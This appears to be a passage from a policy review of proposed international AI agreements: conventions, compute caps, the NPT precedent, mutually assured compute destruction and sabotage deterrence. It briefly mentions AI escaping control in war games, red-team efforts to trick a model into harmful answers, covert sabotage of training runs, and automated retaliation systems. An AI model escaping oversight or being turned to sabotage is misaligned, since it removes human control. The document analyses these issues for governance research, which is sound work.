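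MacAskill sketches an agreement of this kind in a research note for Forethought. The agreement would define in advance a threshold marking the start of an intelligence explosion. Once AI crossed the threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and host a convention to draft treaties for the period ahead.

Technical benchmarks, investment figures and economic indicators would serve as guidelines, but a panel of leading experts would decide whether AI had crossed the threshold. Relying on a panel is sensible because a benchmark that looks meaningful today may be useless in two years. But a few people could then halt the work of some of the world's most valuable companies, so governments and companies would fight over who sat on the panel. MacAskill does not specify who would appoint it.

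The panel would need to act before AI could cause a catastrophe and before one country had far more power than the rest, while other countries could still threaten to steal the leader's models, withhold chipmaking equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons. But it would have to wait until politicians could see an intelligence explosion coming and delegates could use good AI systems to help them deliberate. There may be no time that meets both requirements. If politicians take the danger seriously only when AI is already doing most of the research, the leader's advantage may already be growing quickly.

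Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too, although the United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter Americans mostly wrote.

The delegates would decide whether to restrict further AI development, how much to spend on safety and how widely to spread superintelligence. They would also draft rules for new weapons, for resources in space and the oceans, and for the rights, if any, of digital beings. Other treaties would protect democracy and people's incomes once machines could replace soldiers, police and workers. A month is very short for all this, but MacAskill expects much of the drafting to happen earlier, as it often does before a country's constitutional convention. A planned convention would give researchers and officials a reason to start drafting.

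### Why wait until then?

MacAskill thinks the best alternative to waiting is to regulate these matters as soon as possible. He prefers to wait because governments will understand the situation better near the threshold, more of them will be worried, and AI may help them find good agreements. A declared starting point could also prompt politicians to act, which they might never do if AI kept improving a little faster each month.

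The pause is short so that the United States can accept it. Finke cites an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If China paused too, the gap would stay the same. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to six months. If capability were doubling every month, that would cut the American lead from a factor of 128 to a factor of 64. MacAskill acknowledges that a leader only a few months ahead might find even one month too long, and that its rivals would have an extra month to steal its models. He expects the rivals to gain more by taking part in the convention.

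The plan also depends on the explosion's speed. MacAskill's best guess is that it will build up over several months or a few years. If it took only days or weeks, it could be well under way before the delegates arrived, although the parties could agree in advance to pause as soon as AI crossed the threshold. If it were very slow, ordinary diplomacy could be enough.

A reader commenting on Forethought's note adds that many leaders don't expect an intelligence explosion. They may see the treaty as a waste of time, or they may offer generous terms because they never expect to have to honour them. Such terms could help negotiators get signatures, but a government that signed without expecting AI to cross the treaty's threshold would probably reconsider once it did.

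### Would its treaties have teeth?

MacAskill considers the objection that the convention's treaties would "not have teeth" because the United States would soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to honour the treaties, and that they could include ways to enforce them. The delegates might, for example, require all further AI development to go through an international project.

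The hope that the United States would choose to comply relies on R, the value it puts on keeping its word, being high enough. According to MacAskill, the United States might want a convention because holding one would make other countries less likely to steal its models, cut off its supplies or attack first, and because its leaders may fear that an intelligence explosion would cost them their own positions. But the danger from other countries is greatest before the American lead becomes decisive, so it is a stronger reason for the United States to attend than to keep complying a year later.

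Enforcement is the better reply, but waiting until the convention to start building it would be very late. Delegates can draft the rules for an international project in a month, but building one would take longer, because it needs data centres in several countries and safeguards that its strongest member can't remove. If the parties had already built the project, or at least the means to check and shut down one another's data centres, the convention could decide how to use what they had built.

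After the delegates sign a treaty, their states must still ratify it, which in the United States normally takes a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to apply a treaty provisionally while they wait. The negotiators would probably have to rely on this article, or the pause could end months before any of the new rules took effect.

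MacAskill points out that several specialised treaties, including the Montreal Protocol and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, have worked much better than the League of Nations or the United Nations. But neither of those two treaties made the strongest state give up the source of its power. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons in return for a promise about the future.

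### A deadline with no fallback

Forethought's draft treaty for an Intelsat-style project also postpones the hardest decisions. Its members have until five years after AGI, or 2045 at the latest, to replace the interim terms. If they built AGI in 2043, they would have only two years to do so.

AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when the project had reached that point. The other members could lose most of their bargaining power well before five years had passed after such a breakthrough. The 2045 limit at least prevents the members from putting off the talks forever if they never agree that AGI has arrived.

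The draft has no provision for what happens if the members miss the deadline. They might carry on under the interim terms, as Intelsat's members did until their definitive agreements took effect in 1973. The United States would then keep its 52 per cent of the equity and have little reason to hurry. The treaty might instead lapse, ending the limit on training outside the project. That would also suit the United States if it had the most chips and the best engineers.

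Negotiators could write a fallback into the treaty, such as a rule that no member may cast more than 40 per cent of the votes after the deadline, the cap Intelsat eventually adopted. The United States would then have a reason to negotiate on time, but it might also refuse to sign, or use its votes to amend the fallback before it applied.

### When should the limits be relaxed?

A government may be willing to accept a ban now and settle later how to end it. Finke examines what should trigger that decision, assuming that the NATO countries and China have agreed to cap the computing power used to train a model. The parties would raise the cap in steps as they met certain conditions, and a high enough cap would effectively end the agreement.

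Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. A condition is accurate if it tracks whether the risks have fallen, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it. It is verifiable if everyone can tell when the parties have met it. It preserves sovereignty if it leaves a state a plausible way to leave after changing its mind. Finally, it should have a good precedent in earlier treaties. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that the signatories fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

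| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Enough progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
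| Set the condition later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Only preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, scores high on accuracy, but it is hard to decide how much is enough. A council of experts could estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might not accept its judgement or share its attitude to risk. The council could instead check for particular achievements, such as a mathematical proof that an AI system meets its safety requirements, or a model that testers can't trick into giving harmful answers. Finke describes a system that survived about 3,000 hours of such testing without anyone fully defeating it. Several people did so within five days when its developers opened it to the public.

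The other conditions would be easier to check but could mislead. A government or company that wanted to keep the limits could stage an AI incident, and a period without incidents under a training cap would be weak evidence of what would happen without the cap. If the parties had to create a global project before lifting the cap, any state whose membership was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join. A fixed end date would let companies prepare to restart and give opponents of the ban a date to organise around.

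Finke recommends a five-year agreement that creates a new organisation to propose the conditions. These conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties can't agree on them after five years, they may extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, whose parties mostly promised to do research. They agreed on binding cuts two years later in the Montreal Protocol. AI develops too quickly to leave it unrestricted in the meantime, so Finke would impose the limits immediately and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them. This is better than promising only to talk, because nobody can lawfully build superintelligence during the wait.

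The agreement's weak point comes after five years, when it presumably ends if the parties can't agree on the conditions or on an extension. Norland could therefore reject every condition the organisation proposed, refuse the extension and start training when the term ran out. Finke suggests that a chosen group of signatories could approve the conditions for everyone, which would solve this problem if the group could act without Norland. But Norland would have to accept that rule when it signed.

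### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) shows how a promise to decide later can turn out. It took effect in 1970 and now has 191 parties, most of which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China), which commit to pursuing disarmament.

The superpowers had wanted a permanent treaty. Italy, Switzerland and others refused to commit permanently without knowing whether the nuclear states would disarm, so the negotiators agreed on 25 years. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for "an additional fixed period or periods". The clause didn't specify what would happen if no option won a majority.

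Jean du Preez helped prepare South Africa's position for the 1995 conference that made this decision. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference*, du Preez (2026) recalls that many developing countries wanted to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time. One version, the "red light", required a majority vote before each new period. Under the "green light" version, a new period would begin automatically unless a majority blocked it.

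These versions could easily produce opposite results. The treaty had 178 parties in 1995, so a majority was 90. Suppose 80 states wanted to renew it, 60 wanted to end it and 38 had no firm view. With a red light, the renewal would fail because its supporters would be ten votes short. With a green light, the treaty would continue because its opponents would be thirty votes short.

South African officials first favoured extending the treaty for 15-year periods, each requiring a vote. Their deputy president, Thabo Mbeki, overruled them because he thought the treaty too important to risk. He proposed making it permanent while adopting disarmament principles that would carry moral weight. His proposal became the basis of the compromise.

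The United States campaigned hard to make the treaty permanent. American officials reminded Mexico, which wanted a different outcome, that the United States had recently helped rescue its economy. They also maintained that the treaty would continue even if the conference failed to decide, which made holding out look pointless. President Bill Clinton also wrote to Nelson Mandela, but du Preez found no evidence that American pressure changed South Africa's position.

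The United Nations' *Final Document* (1995) lists 111 sponsors of a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension and 14 of an Indonesian proposal for fixed periods. Du Preez doubts that all 111 would have voted for indefinite extension, because some delegates privately admitted that they had signed without instructions from home. Two advocacy groups that studied the delegations' speeches counted at most 73 states in favour of indefinite extension without conditions. Still, at least 22 sponsors would have had to abandon a position they had publicly endorsed to deny the Canadian proposal a majority.

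The 1995 conference extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely without a vote. According to the United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995), its president, Jayantha Dhanapala, announced on 11 May that a majority clearly existed and adopted the extension. Malaysia and Nigeria criticized the decision but remained in the treaty. Malaysia objected that a secret ballot would have gone differently and that the nuclear states now had a "carte blanche". Nigeria warned that permanence would remove the urgency from disarmament.

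### What the other states got in return

The extension was part of a package, as *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) explains. The parties agreed to finish negotiating a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and to negotiate a ban on producing the material for bombs. The nuclear states promised "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce their arsenals. A separate resolution supported a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mattered a lot to the Arab states. The parties would still hold a review conference every five years, but they would hold more preparatory meetings and would have to identify what they should do next.

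Canada called the result "permanence with accountability". Iran went further and described the extension as conditional on the other decisions. But Rauf and Johnson, in *After the NPT's Indefinite Extension*, called the decisions "interlinked but not conditional", and later events have supported their view. The treaty would stay in force even if the nuclear states kept none of their promises.

They have done some of it. The United States and Russia cut their arsenals considerably, mostly under treaties with each other, and negotiators finished the test ban in 1996. But the ban has not entered into force, negotiations on bomb material have never properly begun, and the Middle East still has no such zone.

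The review conferences have had mixed results. In 2000 the parties agreed on thirteen steps towards disarmament, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear states to eliminate their arsenals. In 2010 they adopted an action plan. PIR Center's *Experts on the NPT Indefinite Extension* includes the argument that permanence made both agreements possible by letting states concentrate on strengthening the treaty. This is plausible, since they no longer had to worry about its survival.

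The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. In 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to the Ukrainian nuclear plant it was occupying. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) attributes the latest failure largely to a sentence declaring that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. The war over Iran's nuclear programme had made compromise harder, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear states for resisting serious talks on disarmament.

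Those five states disagreed about almost everything else in 2026, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. An early version included the principle that the treaty's indefinite extension does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons. Dhanapala had told the 1995 conference much the same thing just after it adopted the extension. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the principle was gone by the fourth revision.

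### What the non-nuclear states lost

Before 1995, the non-nuclear states had leverage because the nuclear states wanted their votes to keep the treaty going. They could use those votes only once. Since then they have been able to criticise the nuclear states at each review, reject a final document or withdraw, but they can't make the treaty's survival depend on disarmament. When the 2026 conference failed, everyone's legal duties stayed the same and the parties scheduled the next conference for 2031. A nuclear state loses little if a review fails, so it has little reason to make concessions to save one.

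They gave up less than it may seem, though, because a threat to end the treaty would not have been very convincing. If the treaty had lapsed, many of them would have had to worry about a neighbour building a bomb. Mbeki thought that risk too great, and other governments probably did too.

Regular renewals could also have ended the treaty. Du Preez accepts that permanence weakened the non-nuclear states' bargaining position, but points out that a 25-year extension would have required another decision at the review conference held in 2022. Russia had just invaded Ukraine, and he thinks the parties might have been unable to agree on another period. A majority might have been able to renew the treaty over a Russian objection, but the future of a treaty that 190 states relied on would have been in doubt during a war.

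The bargain in an AI treaty could be similar. Most countries would give up training large models now, and the leading states would promise to share the benefits or the control later. If the treaty became permanent before the leading states delivered, the other countries could respond only with reviews and complaints. They would do better to keep the right to vote on renewal until the leading states had handed over something hard to take back, such as control of some of the chips.

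### Which side can afford to wait

When parties have to reach a new agreement by a certain date, the ones that would be happiest without a deal can demand the most. What happens by default therefore matters as much as who gets a vote:

| Agreement | If the parties can't agree | Who can best afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill's convention | The American pause ends after a month | The United States |
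| Intelsat-style project | Unclear, but the interim terms may continue | The United States |
| Finke's five-year agreement | The limits presumably lapse | The state closest to superintelligence |
| MIRI's ban | The ban continues | A Council member that prefers the ban |
| NPT before 1995 | Disputed | Non-nuclear states, if they could accept a lapse |
| NPT since 1995 | The treaty continues | The nuclear states |

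An expiry date helped the weaker states in the NPT because the stronger ones badly wanted the treaty to last. The treaty stopped other countries from getting the bomb while the nuclear states kept theirs. If a ban on superintelligence mostly restrained the leader, Norland, then Norland would be glad to see it lapse, and an expiry date would give Norland the leverage. The other eleven parties should therefore want the ban to continue until they agree to end it.

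If ending the ban required everyone's consent, any party could keep it in place indefinitely, as either Council member could under MIRI's draft. Norland would foresee this and might not sign. A majority vote would be a reasonable compromise. Seven of the twelve parties could renew the ban against Norland's wishes, or end it once they thought that was safe. Norland could still withdraw if the treaty had an exit clause, but it would have to do so openly and serve out the notice period.

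The parties could also choose different defaults for different parts of a treaty. In a joint project, the limit on outside training could continue until the parties replaced it, while the leading state's extra votes could expire on a fixed date. That state would then have to negotiate to keep its extra votes, but it couldn't escape the training limit by letting the talks fail.

If the pause in MacAskill's convention lasted until the delegates agreed, instead of ending after a month, the United States would have a strong reason to make concessions. But its rivals would have a reason to stall, especially if they were secretly catching up, and the United States would be much less likely to promise the pause. The parties could limit the stalling by letting a majority of the delegations end the pause, or by extending it only a month at a time while inspectors confirmed that everyone else had paused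 too.

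## Making each side's computing power destroyable by its rival

The world's stock of AI chips would change little during a one-month pause, but it would grow during a ten-year pause unless the parties also stopped building data centres. If such a deal collapsed, the state that broke it could race ahead with far more computing power than anyone had when they signed. One solution is to let states build data centres only where a rival can destroy them. A state that broke the deal would then risk losing most of the computing power it had gained during the pause.

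This arrangement, mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), is central to Plan A, the course that the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends. The project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to superintelligence ends in disaster. Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote *AI 2040* with five others, doesn't expect governments to follow Plan A by default. The notes to his July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if that happened, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

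### A slowdown that keeps building chips

In the scenario, the United States and China strike the deal in 2029, shortly before AI systems can take over AI research. They forbid an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the authors calling for a "verified slowdown".

The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, find nearly all the existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. Companies keep training better models there, under a capability limit that the two countries raise together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as good as the best human experts, and use those systems to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

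AI companies would also have to publish how they train their models and what they run in their research data centres, so that rival companies, foreign governments and the public could spot a dangerous experiment. Other countries with AI programmes or chip factories would join over a year or two. Each government would still regulate its own companies.

MIRI's draft lets its Council cap chip production, but Plan A lets the number of chips grow enormously. Kokotajlo's main reason is safety. A safer way of building AI may need ten times as much computing power as a riskier one, for example because the model has to write out its reasoning in words that people can check. Developers with plenty of chips can use the safer method. The extra chips would also make people richer, which should help keep the deal popular.

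### Why its authors plan for the deal to fail

Alexander thinks the deal would probably collapse if the parties did nothing with it for fifty years. He points out that New START and its predecessor lasted a few decades, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo imagines several ways Plan A could fail. One government might stop letting the others see into its data centres, or a war might break out over Taiwan. A new American president might believe companies that say they have found a safe path to superintelligence.

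If the deal ended, the race that followed would be faster than the one it had stopped. Kokotajlo thinks that if the two countries were a year from superintelligence in 2029, they might be only a month from it by 2033, largely because they would have so many more chips. Plan A therefore proposes making the build-up reversible, so that if the deal ends, the chips states built under it are destroyed and everyone returns to roughly where they started.

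Destroying the new chips would return computing power to its old level, but it wouldn't undo progress in algorithms, so researchers could get much more out of the same computing power than before. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that companies would have published years of research, including techniques that governments considered too dangerous to use. A state that broke the deal could start using all of these techniques almost at once.

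### Codes, foreign sites and stored chips

Kokotajlo describes two ways to make the data centres destroyable. The first is to design new American chips to work only while China keeps sending them a coded message, and new Chinese chips to work only while the United States does the same. Either government could then shut down the other's chips without hurting anyone. But each would worry that the other had found a hidden way to run its chips without the message.

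The second method is cruder and harder to cheat. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each could send troops to seize the other's data centres. Kokotajlo expects that the staff would destroy the chips before the troops arrived, so that the other side could not use them. He prefers this to missile strikes on data centres in Northern Virginia, which could easily start a world war. Seizing data centres in Mongolia might also start one, but he thinks that is less likely. He would use both methods, though either might be enough.

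Each side would also keep some chips in storage, where they would not be exposed to MACD, and these stores would match what each country had before the deal. By Davidson's figures, the United States would have 80 per cent of the stored computing power, China 8 per cent and the rest of the world 12 per cent. In the working data centres of 2040, the shares would be 35, 20 and 45 per cent respectively. The stores may make the deal easier for the United States to accept, since it would give up much of its lead while the deal lasted but recover its advantage in chips if the deal failed.

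MACD also fills a gap in MIRI's Article XV, which lets a withdrawal take effect even if the departing state has kept its chips. Under Plan A, a rival could stop most of Norland's chips without Norland's help, whether Norland was withdrawing lawfully or violating the treaty. Negotiators would still have to decide when a lawful withdrawal justified stopping the chips. If giving notice led to immediate destruction, states would avoid giving notice. It would make more sense to keep inspecting the chips until the withdrawal took effect and stop them that day.

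MACD resembles mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Under MACD, however, states agree in advance to make their computing power vulnerable.

### Would anyone host the data centres?

Canada and Mongolia might refuse. Kokotajlo replies that the choice of countries isn't essential and that many governments would probably welcome the offer. Mongolia, for example, has no AI industry and may fear being left out of the AI economy. It could ask for money, information about what the data centres were doing, or ownership of some of them. Hosting would also give it power over the United States, because it could destroy the data centres itself.

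Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A treats the two countries as convenient locations and overlooks their interests as sovereign states. Kyle Corbitt, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of data centres, especially if the reason is that Canada is a soft target for the United States. Mowshowitz doesn't think this would be an especially hard part of the plan if the economics worked out.

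Money would help persuade the hosts, but besides the construction, they would have to accept that a neighbour's army might enter their country during a crisis. Mongolia, which lies between China and Russia, might find this particularly hard. A host could consent to a seizure in the treaty, which would probably give the seizure a better legal basis than MIRI's Protective Actions would have against a state that never signed. But the host's government could withdraw its consent during a crisis, when the other parties were relying on it.

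### How likely must punishment be?

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that superintelligence is worth 100 and that the deal gives Norland 60. If Norland breaks the deal and its rival fails to stop it, Norland gets the whole prize. If the rival destroys its data centres in time, Norland gets nothing and suffers economic damage of 20. Let p be the chance that the rival succeeds. Breaking the deal is then worth

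100(1 − p) − 20p = 100 − 120p

This is less than 60 when p is above one third, so the threat can work even if the rival is more likely than not to fail. But to succeed, the rival has to notice the breach, be able to destroy the data centres quickly, and choose to do it. If the chances of these three things are 80, 80 and 50 per cent, p is 32 per cent, which is below one third, so Norland breaks the deal.

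Davidson sees difficulties with all three and worries most about the choice. Detecting a breach is a problem for every treaty that limits AI, but the other two difficulties are more specific to MACD.

### Destruction could come too late

Even if a rival noticed the breach immediately, a few days' delay in responding could be fatal. Norland might fly in troops to defend its data centres and use its AI to disrupt the rival's armed forces. It might have secretly disabled the switches in its chips long before. It could also copy its models and research elsewhere during the fighting, and so start the next race well ahead. Davidson suggests barring the data centres' owner from having any military presence in or near the host country.

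A third power would make this harder. If Europe caught up with the United States and China, and built some of its data centres within American reach and some within Chinese reach, the United States could no longer stop a European intelligence explosion alone. It would need China to destroy the data centres it couldn't reach. China and Europe might also break the deal together. With 45 per cent of the world's working computing power outside the two superpowers by 2040, negotiators couldn't leave this problem for later.

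Requiring coded messages to keep chips running might make them easier for rivals to disable than relying on where the chips are located. If every European chip needed a code from both Washington and Beijing, either government could stop all of them by withholding its code. But each government added to the system could also shut down everyone else's chips. Kokotajlo expects complicated negotiations over who gets this ability. He wants the major powers to have it and North Korea not to, and thinks disagreement over this could prevent a deal.

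### Destroy or race?

Nuclear deterrence works because a state that strikes first expects its victim to strike back. Under MACD, the strike is the punishment, so fear of being hit back discourages the injured state from punishing anyone. Suppose that the United States starts an intelligence explosion in 2040. China can destroy the American data centres, but it must expect to lose its own:

| | China destroys the American data centres | China races |
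|---|---|---|
| Data centres built under the deal | Both countries lose them | Both countries keep them |
| Immediate cost to China | Enormous | Small |
| Chinese computing power compared with American | About a tenth | A little over half |
| What the United States keeps | Its stored chips, and any models it copied in time | Everything |
| Pace of the race that follows | Closer to the pace before the deal | Much faster |

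If the United States broke the deal, destruction would give China time and take away many American chips. But both countries would then fall back on their stored chips, leaving China even further behind in computing power. If China broke the deal, the United States would also suffer an enormous economic loss, but it would go from having less than twice China's computing power to having ten times as much. The American threat is therefore more believable than China's, which is awkward when the United States starts with the lead. Equal stores of chips would correct this but make the deal less attractive to the United States.

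China's decision would also depend on how much it could still gain by destroying American data centres. Suppose that losing its own data centres would do China 30 units of harm and losing the race would do it 100. If destroying the American centres would cut China's chance of losing the race from 60 to 20 per cent, the expected benefit is 40, which exceeds the harm of 30, so China should go ahead. But if the Americans had already copied their best models, the chance might fall only to 40 per cent. The expected benefit would then be 20, and China would do better to race.

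Kokotajlo accepts that the losses would be huge and thinks they should be, because if they were small, governments would threaten destruction over tariffs. He wants governments to use it only to prevent something worse, such as a rival gaining the power to conquer them. He argues that if the other countries let an American project go ahead, they must have judged that it would probably turn out well for them. The deal would also have given them several more years to study the danger.

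This is a fair argument that Plan A would be better than an immediate race. But it relies on governments judging the danger correctly, and Kokotajlo himself worries most that regulators will approve something dangerous. A government might also be too divided to act. Davidson expects presidents to change and public support for the slowdown to weaken.

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 war games, in which people play governments, companies and AIs. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in quite a few of these games the American and Chinese players agreed to unplug their data centres, usually too late and often after an AI had escaped. This is some evidence that frightened leaders would accept huge losses. However, players don't lose real money or elections, and those players had a common enemy. Under MACD, one government would have to accept the losses because it feared the other.

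### Factories and robots

Destroying only the data centres might not be enough. Norland could replace them using its chip factories, and if it had lost the factories too, its robots could build new ones. Davidson therefore thinks the rival would also have to destroy the factories and the robots. Plan A confines both to special economic zones that the rival can easily attack, so carrying out the threat would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

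In the scenario, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. The rest depend on a citizens' dividend, a regular government payment. Alexander says the payment is tied to computing power and rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. A president who ordered the destruction of a rival's computing power would expect the rival to retaliate against the computing power that paid for most voters' incomes.

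Davidson also expects companies to resist. He notes that the chip designer Nvidia successfully lobbied the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and thinks the pressure against destroying most of the economy would be far greater. The new chip restrictions of November 2026 suggest that the US government doesn't always give the industry what it wants, but American companies would lose far more under MACD, which would take away nearly everything they had built, than the sales they lost to those restrictions.

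The threat would also become less believable as the deal succeeded. In the earlier example, destruction was worth at most 40 to China. If ten more years of growth raised China's loss from it from 30 to 60, China would have no reason to carry out the threat, even when the destruction would work well. The violator would know this, so the deterrent could be weakest when the parties had the most chips.

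### No procedure for smaller disputes

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay discussed on the forum LessWrong, argues that Plan A is only half a deal because it explains how governments could watch and destroy each other's data centres but not how they would settle a disagreement before it came to that.

The essay gives an example from the scenario, in which a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that can keep learning while it works. Chinese regulators see no problem, but American regulators want to ban the method because safety tests happen before a model's release, and a model that keeps learning could change afterwards. The American president calls Xi, and the two threaten and bargain until Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. More generally, the countries ban whatever most of them consider unsafe, and those with more bargaining power have more say.

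Governments usually make agreements to limit this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization, for instance, has a dispute system that is supposed to produce different results than power alone would. Under Plan A, a government would put its economy at its chief rival's mercy without any such system. The essay's author asks whether the plan is "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis" and doubts that a dispute system would be easy to add, because two parties have no natural tie-breaker and neither superpower would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

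A co-author of Plan A replied in the discussion that the team had debated how much structure to include and would happily adopt a better system if someone proposed one. The co-author added that even if governments had to improvise in each dispute, open research and MACD would be a significant improvement on the present situation. Kokotajlo makes a similar case in the interview, arguing that if a Chinese project worried the United States, but not enough for it to destroy the chips, the Americans could use ordinary pressure, such as tariffs or excluding China from the next Olympics.

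The critic replied that the missing procedure would also make governments less willing to sign. They would be accepting a definite danger, that a rival could cripple their economy, to avoid one from AI that still seems diffuse and uncertain to them. A government might destroy its rival's computing power for other reasons. If China's economy came to depend less on chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' computing power. Chinese leaders might worry about an unstable American president.

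A treaty could at least slow such a dispute. It might require both countries to suspend a disputed method for ninety days while experts from each examined it. It might also let a government withhold its codes from a few data centres before threatening all of them. The United States could plausibly do this over a worrying experiment that didn't justify wrecking both economies. China might do the same, but the losses would grow gradually, giving both sides time to settle.

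### Leaving retaliation to a machine

Davidson suggests a drastic fix for the problem of choice. As the number of chips grew, governments could hand the decision to highly reliable AI systems, which would bomb the data centres without asking a human if they detected a breach. In the numerical example, this would raise the chance that the rival chose to act from 50 per cent to nearly 100. If the other chances stayed the same, p would double to 64 per cent and Norland would comply.

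The danger is a false alarm. Suppose each side has one of these systems, and each system has a one in a thousand chance every month of mistaking legal work for a breach. Over ten years, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 21 per cent. The innocent side's system would detect the attack that followed on its data centres and retaliate. Both countries could lose most of their economies even though neither had cheated.

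Mistakes seem more likely here than in nuclear deterrence. The critic of Plan A in the LessWrong discussion points out that radar can show whether missiles are coming, but there is no equally clear signal of danger from AI, and experts often disagree about what is dangerous. Kokotajlo warns that a company could disguise dangerous training as harmless safety research. A system strict enough to catch this would probably also lead to attacks on some genuine safety research, while a more lenient one would miss some breaches. A third country might also fake a breach to make the two superpowers ruin each other.

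Automating only the coded messages would be safer. A suspected breach would stop the chips, but people would decide whether to send troops or bombers. If the alarm were false, the two governments could start sending codes again, so a mistake would be much easier to undo. However, even a short stop could do serious harm in an economy run by AI, and this system wouldn't catch a violator that had secretly disabled its switches.

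### Building fewer chips instead

The parties could avoid much of this problem by not building the chips. Davidson leans towards banning new data centres and chip factories, at least at first, and improving AI slowly through better software. If the deal broke down, the violator would have to build more data centres before it could race at full speed, which would take time. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, a supporter of a similar plan guessed that heavy restrictions on compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

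Kokotajlo finds the alternative reasonable and says he would be very happy with it, but he prefers Plan A's version, partly because governments can destroy chips but can't take back an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are more likely to defeat existing safety methods than larger versions of familiar ones. With fewer chips, he argues, developers would find it harder to use safe but inefficient methods, and the economy would grow more slowly. Davidson adds that software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do.

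Davidson isn't sure which version is safer, but would start with software because governments could reverse that choice more easily. They could start building more chips if they later found that they could reliably detect breaches and destroy data centres. If they built the chips first and then found that they couldn't do this reliably, they would have to scrap data centres and factories that were by then enormously valuable.

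## Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI project

Under MACD, states would agree to make their data centres easy for a rival to destroy. But many data centres are already easy to attack, so a state can threaten its rival's AI project without any agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced a strategy built on such threats, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang led the data company Scale AI at the time.

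MAIM is partly a prediction about what states will do if a rival seems about to build superintelligence alone. They have to fear that the rival will dominate them, or that its AI will escape control and harm everyone, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to sabotage the project. Every great power can foresee the sabotage, so none makes an all-out bid for superintelligence.

The original paper also recommends that governments keep AI projects vulnerable and make their threats clear enough that nobody starts a war by mistake. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper blurs this recommendation with its prediction. Both worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, but were not writing on its behalf.

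### From quiet interference to open attack

The saboteurs would start small, perhaps by covertly interfering with a training run. They could then mount open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each step would give the other side a chance to back down. One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, also counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states.

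Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, list the measures meant to keep deterrence stable. Governments would discuss which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. They would let each other verify what large data centres were doing, and would avoid fortifying their own projects in ways that looked like preparation for a bid for dominance. The original plan also puts data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people.

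The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently. A nuclear power deters attacks because it can retaliate afterwards. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* gives a formula for this. Suppose that a first strike disarms the enemy with probability π and wins a prize V. If it fails, the attacker suffers damage D, and it pays an upfront cost I either way. Striking first is worthwhile only if

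V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

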